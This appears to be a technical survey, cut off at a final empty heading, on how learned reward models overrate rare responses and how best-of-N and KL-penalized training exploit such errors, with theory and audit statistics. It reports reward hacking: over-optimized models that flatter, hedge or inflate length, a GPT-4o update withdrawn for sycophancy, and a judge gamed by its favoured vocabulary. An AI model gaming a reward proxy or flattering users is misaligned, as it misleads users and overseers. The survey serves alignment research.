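# Estimating how often and how badly learned reward models err on rare inputs

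## What reward models are and what their errors look like

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments because training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training shifts the language model toward responses that score well. When the language model is in use, a system can also generate many responses to one prompt and return the one with the highest score.

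Both procedures favor responses that score high, whether the responses are good or the reward model has overrated them. The most harmful of these errors may be so rare that an ordinary test includes none of them, which makes it hard to estimate how often they occur and how much harm they do.

### From comparisons to a score

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. A reward model is trained on many such records, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected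 one.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these records into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference in quality:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Two responses of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. To fit the scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimize the average of −log P(preferred response beats rejected response). Liu and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression on feature differences when the scoring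 layer is linear and the features are fixed. Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write a verdict in words instead, and they can err in the same ways.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it should measure is the true reward. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so experiments use gold labels instead. These are judgments from humans, a stronger model, or an exact checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical answers.

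### How optimization uses the score

The language model before optimization is the base policy, "policy" being the usual word for a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Reinforcement learning changes its parameters to maximize

average proxy reward − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ base policy)

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy. The divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over responses sampled from the optimized policy, where p and q are a response's probabilities under the optimized and base policies. It is measured in nats. For example, if the optimized policy produced only responses that together had a 10% probability under the base policy, and kept their relative probabilities the same, the divergence would be about 2.3 nats.

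The penalty is there because a reward model may be unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, gives the exact solution to this objective. Each response's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(proxy reward / β). A higher proxy reward therefore raises a response's probability exponentially relative to other responses, and the effect is stronger when β is small.

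Best-of-N draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's parameters. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. For N = 10,000 this bound is 8.2 nats, but the actual divergence can be much lower when the base policy has only a few likely responses. Best-of-N also cannot make any response more than N times as probable as it was under the base policy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this fact to limit the damage a flawed reward model can do.

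### Which errors count

Adding five points to a reward model's score for every response to one prompt does not change the differences between those scores. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on these differences, so comparison data cannot reveal the shift. The shift does not affect optimization either. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that two reward functions that differ only by a quantity depending on the prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, and best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy equal to true reward plus a constant, which is numerically wrong everywhere but does not harm selection. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

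Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses with true rewards 2 and 1. A reward model that scores them 7 and 6 is off by five points on each but still ranks the better one higher. Another reward model scores them 1.5 and 1.8. Its errors are smaller on both, but it reverses the order, so choosing the response with the higher score loses one point of true reward.

Overstatement is proxy reward minus true reward once both are on a common scale. One way to remove the harmless offset between them is to subtract from each score the base policy's average score on that prompt. The two rewards must also be in the same units. Multiplying every proxy score by ten doesn't change any rankings or best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as dividing β by ten, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

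Once a scale is fixed, an error is an overstatement of the true reward by more than a chosen threshold, and "how often" is the probability of an error when prompts and responses come from a stated distribution. "How badly" covers both the size of the overstatement and the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest proxy reward instead of the best one available. Even a badly overrated response causes no regret if another response has a higher proxy reward or if the overrated response is the best one available.

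Regret can be no larger than the chosen response's overstatement minus the best response's overstatement, because the chosen response has at least as high a proxy reward as the best response. In the reversed example, the two overstatements are 0.8 and −0.5, so regret can be at most 1.3; the actual regret is 1. Underrating good responses therefore contributes to regret too, though an optimizer has more opportunity to find responses that score too high.

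There is some dispute over whether true reward has a size. Sriraman and Block argue that when people supply only comparisons, a numerical true reward is a somewhat artificial construct. They instead measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy's responses win against a reference. Win rate avoids the problem of scale, but it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as the same single loss, so it is poorly suited to studying rare, severe errors. Sriraman and Block also show that a small error in pairwise ranking does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward.

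### Errors seen in practice

The most familiar error is rewarding length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists other signs of over-optimized chat models: stock phrases, hedging, excessive apology, flattery and, in extreme cases, a single repeated word. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a model judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favored vocabulary, although the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

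The best-known public case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, one training signal came from a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. The flattery was common but the tests did not measure it, so a larger sample on the same benchmarks would not have helped. Rare errors are a different problem, because even a test that measures the right thing may sample too few responses to include one.

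### An error rate needs a distribution

A reward model has a different error rate on each of three distributions, so a claim that it errs 1% of the time is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution. The audit distribution is the set of prompts and responses on which someone checks the reward model, often a fixed benchmark with responses from many different language models. The base policy's distribution is what the language model produces before optimization, and the policy-induced distribution is what it produces afterward.

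Suppose a reward model badly overrates a kind of response that has probability 1 in 10,000 under the base policy, whatever the prompt. An auditor samples 500 responses from the base policy and labels them all perfectly. The chance that none is of the overrated kind is 0.9999 to the power 500, or about 95%, so the audit has only about a 5% chance of including one. If one does appear, the auditor's natural estimate of the rate, 1 in 500, is twenty times too high.

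Best-of-10,000 sampling from the same base policy has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of drawing at least one overrated response. If this kind of response always outscores the others, best-of-N returns one whenever it draws one. The error rate then rises from 0.01% under the base policy to 63% under the policy-induced distribution, with no change in the reward model. At N = 100, it would be 1%.

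Reinforcement learning can also make a policy produce these overrated responses often. Suppose for simplicity that all other responses have the same proxy reward. Under the exact solution above, the overrated kind makes up half of the optimized policy's output once its proxy reward is 9.2β higher than that of the others. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point is then only 3.9 nats, less than half of the ceiling for best-of-10,000. A modest KL divergence therefore does not prove that a policy has avoided rare errors.

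The 63% depends on the error being equally likely at every prompt. If the overrated kind of response instead has probability 1 in 100 on one prompt in a hundred and never occurs on the rest, the average is the same, but best-of-10,000 returns it on only about 1% of prompts, which is virtually all of the prompts where it can occur. So even an exact average error rate under the base policy does not determine the rate after optimization.

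Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result about repairing a reward model by removing one bias. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, repair, true reward and audit distribution, and differ only in the base policy. Any score computed on the audit distribution is the same in all four, even if the auditor knows the true reward exactly. Yet after optimization, the repair raises true reward in some cases and lowers it in others. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not establish how common they are.

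Their experiment gives a real example of a repair that went wrong. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model with an added penalty on length. As the penalty increased from zero to its strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. But a check on length alone would have missed that accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

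### Why ranking accuracy can miss rare errors

Reward models are usually benchmarked on ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which they score the better response above the worse one. In the 1-in-10,000 example, about one in 5,000 random pairs of responses from the base policy contains exactly one overrated response. If the reward model ranks all of these pairs wrongly, its accuracy drops by 0.02 percentage points. A benchmark of 2,000 random pairs would probably contain none of them.

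A bound by Sriraman and Block shows that high accuracy on base-policy responses guarantees little under heavy selection. When one response in each pair comes from best-of-N and the other from the base policy, the ranking error is at most N times the ranking error between two base-policy responses. Here the error between two base-policy responses is 0.02%, so the bound is 2% for N = 100. For N = 10,000 it is 200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

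Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can produce very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) trained one policy against each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Proxy reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper behind one of the main benchmarks, concludes that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF, and that its scores are a better guide for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning.

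None of this shows that rare errors are the cause. Ranking accuracy also ignores the spacing between scores, which affects reinforcement learning, and a benchmark's responses may differ from those of the policy being trained. Accuracy is still useful for rejecting bad reward models, but it provides very little information about the extreme high end of the scores, where *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) locates the errors that make best-of-N deteriorate at large N.

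Several methods provide evidence about reward model errors on rare inputs. Mathematical theory relates how quickly the probability of an error falls with its size to the true reward that optimization gains or loses. Relabeling held-out responses measures an error rate directly, but only on the distribution the responses came from. Importance sampling draws suspicious responses more often and corrects for the oversampling, while extrapolation uses the errors in a sample to estimate the rate of rarer ones. Both can estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting. Adversarial search can show that a reward model greatly overstates the reward of some response, but usually not how probable such an error is. Disagreement among reward models identifies responses on which at least one is wrong, but misses errors they share. Experiments that optimize against a reward model and then check the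 results against gold labels come closest to measuring the loss of true reward, though only for one optimizer at one strength.

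## Theory of how the error tail shapes the result of optimization

Theory can show when rare errors determine the result of optimization, given an assumption about how proxy reward relates to true reward. Best-of-N is the easiest case to analyze because an exact formula gives its expected true reward.

### An exact formula for best-of-N

For a given prompt, a response's score quantile, u, is the probability that a new response from the base policy gets a lower proxy reward, so a response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the base policy's output. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u. If ties are negligible, a response sampled from the base policy is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1.

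Suppose the first of N draws falls at quantile u. It wins if the other N − 1 draws all fall lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N u^(N−1), and

expected true reward of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At N = 1 the density is flat, so the formula gives the base policy's average. At N = 64, 47% of the weight lies on the top 1% of scores.

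Suppose Q is 0.6 everywhere except in the top 1%, where it is 0. This defect lowers the average true reward by only 0.006, to 0.594. But best-of-N avoids the defect only if none of its N draws lands in the top 1%, so its expected true reward is 0.6 × 0.99^N, which is about 0.32 for N = 64 and 0.05 for N = 256.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the formula to bound the effect of such defects. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true reward. When Nδ is small, the factor multiplying the range is about Nδ, so a defect has little effect until N approaches 1/δ.

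The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every score or mapping the scores to a fixed interval does not change its result as long as the order stays the same.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

An extra draw changes the selection only if it outscores the best one so far, which is typically about 1/N below the top of the ranking. Going from N to N + 1 draws therefore helps if Q slopes upward near quantile 1 − 1/N and hurts if it slopes downward. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of true reward against N never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises throughout, more draws never hurt. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, true reward either does the same as N grows or falls from the start.

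Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a broader theorem. It covers any selection method with one strength setting that, when turned up, shifts probability smoothly toward higher scores. Best-of-N and the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective both qualify. Their theorem is that for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls when Q slopes upward at the lowest scores and downward at the highest.

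This explains why so many experiments find a single peak, but the theorem is too strong as stated. Let Q be 0 in the bottom half of scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so the expected reward rises, falls and rises again. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about fixed functions to one that changes with the strength of selection.

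Gui and colleagues show that the single peak does follow for best-of-N when Q has one peak. They point out that an average over prompts may not meet this condition, because easy and hard prompts can peak at different quantiles. So a method that stops at the first downturn, or searches for a single best N, needs some evidence about the shape of Q.

### Three kinds of error tail

The shape of Q depends on the errors. Gui and colleagues analyze a simple model in which the proxy reward is the sum of a bounded true reward and an error independent of it. In this model, a very high score can come from a very good response or a very large error.

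The simplest version has only correct responses, worth 1, and incorrect ones, worth 0. A correct response gets score s when the error is s − 1, and an incorrect one gets it when the error is s. By Bayes' rule, seeing score s multiplies the odds that the response is correct by p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the error. At high scores, this factor depends on how steeply the density falls over one unit far out in the tail.

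The table shows the chance that a response is correct when half of all responses are correct. It covers Gaussian (bell curve), Laplace and Student t error distributions, each with a scale parameter of 1. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with every unit of distance from the center. The Student t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has a heavy, power-law tail.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
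|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 97% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student t | 75% | 71% | 60% | 51% |

A Gaussian density falls by a larger factor with each additional unit of error, so as scores rise, a large error soon becomes a much less plausible explanation for the score than a good response. Under a Laplace error, every high score is equally strong evidence of quality. Under the Student t error, the densities at errors of 99 and 100 are almost the same, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the response is correct.

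Gui and colleagues prove the same pattern for any bounded true reward. As N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N approaches the highest possible value if the error is Gaussian, levels off between the base policy's average and the maximum if the error is Laplace, and returns to the base policy's average if the error is heavy-tailed.

The error distribution also affects how quickly expected true reward changes with N. With Gaussian errors it improves slowly. If true reward varies continuously up to its maximum, squaring N removes only about 29% of the remaining gap once N is large. With Laplace errors, best-of-N approaches its plateau quickly, and further samples add little. With Student t errors, where fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail, and half the responses correct, the best N is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. With three degrees of freedom,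 expected true reward falls back to about 0.58 at N = 1,000 and 0.52 at N = 100,000.

A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delays the fall in true reward but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512, with 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. Under one heavy-tailed error, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in true reward from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where true reward has a standard deviation of 1. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at N = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed error into Gaussian error also makes true reward fall eventually, and a smaller share only delays the fall.

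El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier found a similar pattern for a selector that keeps only the top-scoring fraction of options. With a bounded goal and exponential error, the goal plateaus. With a sufficiently heavy power-law error, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top options. Their rough rule for such power-law errors is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

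### Errors that are larger on bad responses

If the error is independent of true reward, best-of-N does at least as well on average as a random response, even when the error has very heavy tails. A response with higher true reward is at least as likely to pass any score threshold, so the responses that pass are on average at least as good as the full set.

Gaussian errors can break this guarantee if their spread depends on quality. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect half have scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 45% at 3, 14% at 4 and 1.5% at 5, so nearly all of the extreme scores come from incorrect responses even though correct ones score higher on average.

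At a high score s, the logarithm of a Gaussian density is roughly −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. A difference in σ changes this by an amount proportional to s², while a difference in average score changes it only in proportion to s, so at high enough scores the difference in σ has the larger effect. Gui and colleagues prove that if a single level of true reward has the largest error variance, best-of-N converges to that level. If that level is below average, heavy selection does worse than choosing at random.

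They also simulated errors whose variance was largest on the worst responses. In four of six settings, true reward peaked and then fell significantly by N = 512. The largest fall was 1.94, more than the distance from the average to the best possible true reward, so selection ended up worse than random choice. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. When the variance was largest on the best responses instead, true reward was highest at N = 512 in all six settings.

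Some kinds of dependence between true reward and error are harmless. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the case where the two are jointly Gaussian, so they can be correlated but the error's spread is the same at every level of true reward. They prove that true reward keeps growing under selection if its variance is larger than the error's. In this model, the average true reward at a given score is a linear function of the score, so if the proxy is positively correlated with true reward overall, average true reward keeps rising even at the highest scores.

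Their second example runs counter to the usual result that lighter error tails are less harmful. True reward has an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and the error has a power-law tail. The largest errors tend to fall on responses with true reward near 0. Selection drives true reward to 0, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given large error is then stronger evidence that the true reward is small.

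El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heavier at lower levels. Selection then lowers average true reward without limit. Measuring the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad responses would not reveal this problem.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, which creates another way to fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

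The proof constructs such a policy. It shifts the scores so that the base policy's average is 0, then picks a target c for the new policy's average and a much higher threshold t. The new policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t and lowers the probability of all other responses to compensate, keeping the relative probabilities within each group the same. The responses scoring above t therefore contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the average.

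The KL divergence of this policy is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t, so as t increases, the KL divergence approaches zero while the gain in proxy reward stays at c or more. Since c can be arbitrarily large, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero.

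For example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, and take c = 100 and t = 1,000,000. The new policy gives an extreme response once in every 10,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 100, while its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.003 nats. If the probability of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the same construction would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats, or one nat for each unit of reward gained.

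To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues rely on the reward depending only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of every text whose reward is above the threshold by the same factor, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over rewards, so it is also small.

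A second theorem shows that if true reward is light-tailed under the base policy, any policy with a very small KL divergence from the base policy must have nearly the same average true reward. Together, the two theorems mean that a policy can have enormous proxy reward with almost no improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

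The theorems show that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true reward might grow too. In a discussion of their forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses, whose scores would stand out as outliers. Kwa and colleagues conceded the point and changed their claim that detection could be "impossible" to "difficult", but they still worried about future training methods in which people cannot observe such outliers.

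Other measures of distance penalize these policies much more. Chi-squared divergence, for example, averages the ratio of new to old probability, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. The policy in the example above has a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion. An update to another of the group's posts, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, describes a later proof by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that a limit on chi-squared divergence, together with a minimum correlation between proxy and true reward, bounds the overstatement. According to the update, such a limit is restrictive and probably useful only when the base policy is already capable.

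### What the light-tailed theorem needs

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for cases where the error and true reward are independent and light-tailed. If true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero.

This follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, whose weighting factor, exp(proxy reward / β), equals exp(true reward / β) × exp(error / β). Because the error is independent of true reward, the second factor does not change the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore achieves the same average true reward as if it had optimized true reward directly with the same β, but with a larger KL divergence.

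This argument requires exp(proxy reward / β) to have a finite average under the base policy, since otherwise there is no optimal policy. Light tails don't guarantee this. With the tail e^(−t), each extra unit of reward adds one nat of KL divergence, so for any β below 1 the penalty is smaller than the gain and the objective has no maximum. Since β goes to zero in the theorem, the tails must be lighter than every exponential, as Gaussian tails are.

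Kwa and colleagues give explicit tail conditions in a related theorem about keeping only responses whose proxy reward passes a threshold. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential in a regular way, average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, average true reward returns to its starting level. Both results assume that the error and true reward are independent.

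*When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an intuition for why the tails matter. If a Gaussian quantity is already four standard deviations above average, the chance that it is more than five above is under 1%. A very high sum of Gaussian true reward and error is therefore most likely to come from moderately high values of both. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two fairly large ones, so a very high sum comes almost entirely from whichever part has the heavier tail.

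### Testing the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that error is independent of quality. A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of judging happiness by counting smiling faces, which works in ordinary situations but fails in a world full of artificial faces. That failure looks nothing like random noise. The authors agreed that independence was a strong assumption. They had chosen it to show that optimization can fail even when error is unrelated to quality, and said that outcomes worse than no optimization would require some dependence.

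Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. On a programming benchmark, using three of the models to choose the best of 32 responses gave fewer correct programs than choosing at random. If a model's error were independent of a response's true quality, on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order, this could happen only by chance. Such failures were rare on the other tasks, and the result does not show how common dependent error is there.

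Kwa and colleagues also write that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and they show that the obvious way to relax it fails. In their counterexample, true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has mean 0 everywhere, but its standard deviation is 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased, light-tailed, and perfectly accurate on the best responses, yet strong selection no longer raises true reward without limit. True reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because selection still favors the best responses within the noisy band. Moving the band to between −2 and −1 would make the limit −1, worse than random choice.

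Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true reward eventually fell when they optimized against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they sampled, and light-tailed error should have prevented that fall if it were independent of true reward. Their main explanation is that the error is not independent, and they suggest that high-error responses tend to have features that people dislike. They also allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the models they tested, or that the models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors.

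The other doubtful assumption is that rewards have a heavy tail. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many texts. Their rewards therefore have a maximum, while a literal heavy tail has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues respond that a distribution is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it includes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

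The result of reinforcement learning depends on whether any text's reward is large compared with how improbable the text is. In the earlier 1-in-10,000 example, the overrated responses made up half of the optimized policy's output once their scores led the rest by 9.2β. A single text with base probability q must lead by about β ln(1/q) to make up half of the output. For a 500-token text whose tokens each have a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, that lead is 1,000β. A reward model with a modest maximum score could not give the text that lead unless β were very small.

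Limiting the range of the scores can therefore protect reinforcement learning from the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct, though they warn that it can introduce new errors. A stock-trading system trained on clipped profits, for example, would get the same reward for a very large gain as for one at the limit, and likewise for losses. Limiting the range does not protect best-of-N, because squeezing the scores into a fixed interval leaves their order unchanged. The defect in the top 1% in the first example is just as harmful when every score lies between 0 and 1.

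Aminian and colleagues use an error measure that shows how strong selection makes rare errors matter even when all errors are bounded. They first rescale the true and learned rewards so that each is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base policy. Their measure is (1/k) × ln(average of exp(k × squared error)), where k is the strength of selection. For k near 0, this is the ordinary mean squared error, and for very large k it approaches the largest squared error on any response. If a reward model is almost exact except on 1 response in 10,000, where the squared error is close to 1, the measure is about 0.0001 for k near 0 and about 0.54 for k = 20.

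## Estimating error rates by relabeling held-out responses

The most direct way to estimate a reward model's error rate is to draw responses it was not trained on, obtain gold labels for them and count the errors. The auditor has to choose the distribution of prompts and responses to sample from, and should decide what counts as an error before seeing any labels. A simple rule is to call a response overrated if its score is above a fixed cutoff but labelers judge it to be bad.

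### What a count of errors implies

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent labels is (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. An audit that finds no errors therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 labels with no errors, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such labels.

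When the audit finds errors, the exact binomial interval gives a lower limit as well. For k errors in n labels, the 95% interval's upper limit is the error rate at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%. For one error in 500 labels, the interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%. In the earlier example, where a 1-in-10,000 error turned up among 500 responses, the natural estimate was twenty times too high, but this interval includes the true rate. The interval's width relative to the estimate depends mainly on the number of errors found. To get within about 20% of the true rate, an auditor needs about 100 errors, which means a million labels if one response in 10,000 is overrated.

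These calculations assume independent labels, but labels for responses to the same prompt can be correlated. In the extreme case, where the reward model overrates either all of the responses to a prompt or none of them, labeling ten responses to each of 30 prompts provides only 30 independent labels. An audit that finds no errors then gives an upper bound of about 10%. Labeling one response per prompt avoids the problem.

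A count of errors also doesn't measure their size. If no overstatement can exceed some maximum M, finding no errors in n relabeled responses implies that errors add at most about 3M/n to the average overstatement. Without a maximum, a single unseen kind of error could dominate the average.

Finally, the interval applies only to the distribution the responses came from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF uses the reward model only on the training prompts and the current policy's outputs. An error rate measured on a benchmark of other models' responses may therefore be misleading.

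### Labeling the highest scores

Scoring a response costs far less than labeling it, so an auditor can score many responses and label only those that optimization is likely to select. Suppose the auditor generates 1,000 responses to each of 300 prompts, scores them all, and labels one response per prompt, chosen at random from the ten highest-scoring. If none of the 300 labeled responses is overrated, the rule of three bounds the error rate within the top 1% of scores at 1%. Overrated responses in that top 1% therefore make up at most about 1 in 10,000 of all responses. Random sampling would take 30,000 labels to reach the same bound.

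*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for concentrating on high scores. It models the proxy reward as a rearrangement of the true reward and computes the exact result of KL-penalized training. If the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. If the proxy ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate soon approaches the best achievable. The analysis leaves out random error, since it assumes that two responses with the same true reward always get the same proxy score.

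Labels from the top 1% don't measure error rates at lower scores, though, and best-of-10 picks a response from below the top 1% about 90% of the time. An auditor concerned with best-of-N at small N therefore needs labels from several score bands. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a similar design to check language model outputs, grouping them by the model's stated confidence without treating that confidence as a probability of being correct. It warns that auditing mostly low-confidence outputs can underrepresent errors among confident ones.

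Even within the band, the bound applies to the average error rate, not the rate at the upper edge, because the labeled responses are drawn uniformly from the band. Suppose every response in the top 0.005% of scores is overrated and no others in the band are. Then 0.5% of the band is overrated, and a sample of 300 labeled responses has a 22% chance of including none of the overrated ones. Best-of-1,000 would return an overrated response about 5% of the time, and best-of-20,000 about 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that no best-of-N curve measured up to a finite N can rule out a fall at larger N.

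An auditor who knows which N the system will use can instead run best-of-N at that N and label the winners. If 300 winners of best-of-1,000 are all good, the error rate of best-of-1,000 is at most about 1%, wherever the overrated responses are in the ranking. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) audits predicted rewards for robot control and likewise checks only the candidates with the highest predicted value in their pool.

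### Early relabeling of optimized responses

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization the labelers' preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the heavily optimized policies had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with at most 8.2 nats for best-of-10,000.

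*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) examined how accurate Anthropic's reward models were at high scores. On ordinary held-out data, the reward models for helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that the difference between two scores accurately predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring response. But among pairs in which both scores were above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the responses came from the base models, 70% for responses from best-of-N sampling, and 67% for responses from policies trained with RLHF.

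That decline does not by itself show that errors are larger at high scores. The researchers point out that good responses may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contained fewer of them, and that two high scores tend to be close together. Their comparison of policies saved at different points in training is stronger evidence. Crowdworkers preferred the later policies, but by less than the reward model predicted. The researchers attribute a significant part of the gap to the change in the distribution of responses. Like the summarization study, theirs measured average preferences rather than the rate of rare, severe errors.

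### Good overall agreement can hide poor choices

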